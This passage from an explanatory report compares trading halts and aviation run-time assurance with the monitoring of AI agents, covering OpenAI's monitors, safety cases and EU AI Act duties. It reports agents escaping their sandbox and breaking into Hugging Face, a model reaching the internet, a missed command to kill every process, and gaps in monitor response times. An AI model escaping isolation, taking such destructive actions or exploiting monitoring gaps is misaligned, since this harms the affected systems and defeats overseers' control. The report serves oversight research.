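Stock markets have long used automatic halts. US exchanges normally stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Separate rules pause trading in any individual stock whose price moves too fast.

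The flash crash of May 2010 provides some of the best evidence that a short pause can help. According to the US regulators' report that September, an automatic mechanism stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. No person could have decided on that pause in time. But the crash was a single event, and the prices of many individual shares continued to fall for some minutes after the pause.

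In March 2020, the 7% rule halted trading in the US stock market on four days, and the index did not fall by 13% on any of them. The halts may have worked, but nobody can observe how those days would have gone without them.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. On two of the first four trading days, the market hit the first limit, reopened and reached the second within minutes. The regulator then suspended the scheme. A common explanation is that traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins, which makes the halt more likely. The two limits were also so close together that the pause was unlikely to calm traders.

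Agents could learn to anticipate a limit in the same way. For shared resources, Reid and colleagues therefore advise platforms not to reveal exactly what triggers a halt. Secrecy makes the limit harder to exploit, but it also prevents honest participants from planning for it and makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the platform applies it fairly.

Stopping some parts of a connected system while others keep running can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders had difficulty pricing funds while some of the shares in them were not trading. If the server company stopped only the traffic agent, the repair agent would keep restarting servers while nobody redistributed their load.

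### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers use a more exact version of the safety loop, called run-time assurance. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify flies the aircraft, with a simple, verified backup ready to take over. A monitor predicts the aircraft's path and, if it looks unsafe, switches to the backup while the backup can still recover.

The F-16 fighter has carried a system of this kind since 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot has not reacted by the last safe moment, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for trading halts, because a jet heading for the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

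The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding the ground third. This order makes sense because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Many users of Claude Code reacted similarly to permission requests.

Three aviation accidents show how automatic protection can fail. In 2002, two aircraft collided above Überlingen in Germany after an onboard system told one crew to climb and an air traffic controller told it to descend. The crew obeyed the controller, and 71 people died. A company needs a rule in advance for whose decision prevails when its monitor blocks an action that an engineer has approved. In the Boeing 737 MAX, software meant to help pilots repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. In the network fault at the server company, the repair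 agent also acts on one misleading measurement, though without causing harm. A second measurement, such as a response time taken on the server itself, would have revealed the error.

Only part of the method transfers to language-model agents. A monitor can use the laws of motion to predict an aircraft's path a few seconds ahead, and pulling up is nearly always a good response when the aircraft is approaching the ground. The server company can predict queues from load and capacity, so it can build a reliable monitor for restarts. But it has no comparable formula to predict where a conversation between its third agent and an angry customer's agent will lead, and no single reply is always safe.

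### What developers say they run

OpenAI has published the most detail about monitoring its own agents. In July it described a monitor of action sequences, which it tested by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, without saying how many, and that those they missed were all of low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model could stop on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. The same command could have done serious damage on a server with customers' work on it.

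OpenAI published this account on 20 July, one week after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company had switched off monitoring for the test in which this happened, so the break-in does not show that the monitor failed, only that even a good monitor is no help where it is not used. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the training and internal use of its most advanced models and had not covered all work with tools.

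In the system that OpenAI described in August, small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule reverses the approach taken in June, when responders saw the improvised message board and let the run continue. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

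Together, the two periods could last an hour. An agent that acts every 30 seconds takes 120 actions in that time. Staff may respond much faster, but a company whose agents can do serious damage within minutes would need automatic limits as well.

Later detection figures are better. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test with hindsight, so a real case from September is more informative. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes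 later. The system did not prevent the escape, but its alert left time to investigate during the run.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Each model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also sets teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of their isolation. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) adds that research work stops automatically if monitoring detects internet access, and that the models' output stops within 35 seconds of an order to stop. At one restart every 30 seconds, that delay would still allow two more restarts, enough to overload the server company's website.

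All of these detection times and results come from OpenAI. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident studied what the agents had done and did not assess the later monitoring. Independent testers would plant failures in ordinary work without telling the monitoring staff, then report missed cases, response times and false alarms. Anthropic's published miss rate for the classifier in Claude Code is also self-reported.

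### Safety cases for systems that change

Developers are also starting to write down why they think a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters most for systems that change. A safety case for the server company would argue that the website will not collapse at up to 850 requests a second with one faulty server. When a second server fails, the argument no longer applies, even if every statement in it is true. The company can detect this change with runtime monitoring, which makes the monitor part of the safety case's evidence.

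In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models continues. It described full safety cases as a goal not yet reached, because new abilities make AI systems harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Whether these safety cases meet the standard of other industries depends on their arguments and evidence, and on whether someone outside the company has the right to reject them.

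### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most of what developers have announced is voluntary. The EU AI Act makes some of it compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or serve as safety components of critical infrastructure. A group of agents that decides on personal loans in the EU would normally fall under these rules. The server company's repair agent probably would not, unless it protected critical digital infrastructure.

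| Who | Main duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) | Design it so that people can understand it, override it and bring it to a halt in a safe state; collect data on how it performs in use; report serious incidents |
| Deployer (the organisation that uses it) | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority; monitor the system; suspend it and inform the provider if it presents a risk; keep logs for at least six months |

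The Act also requires providers to make the people in charge of oversight aware of automation bias. The deadline for reporting a serious incident is normally 15 days and is shorter for the most severe cases.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess risks and report serious incidents since August 2025.

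The Act requires effective oversight but sets no response time. A company could appoint a trained engineer, give her a stop button and still lose ten servers before she presses it. Whether this oversight counts as effective will depend on technical standards, regulators and courts.

The rules on monitoring require a provider, where relevant, to analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems after release. If its agent interacts with other companies' agents, the provider may have only some of the records it needs, because the rest are in those companies' logs.
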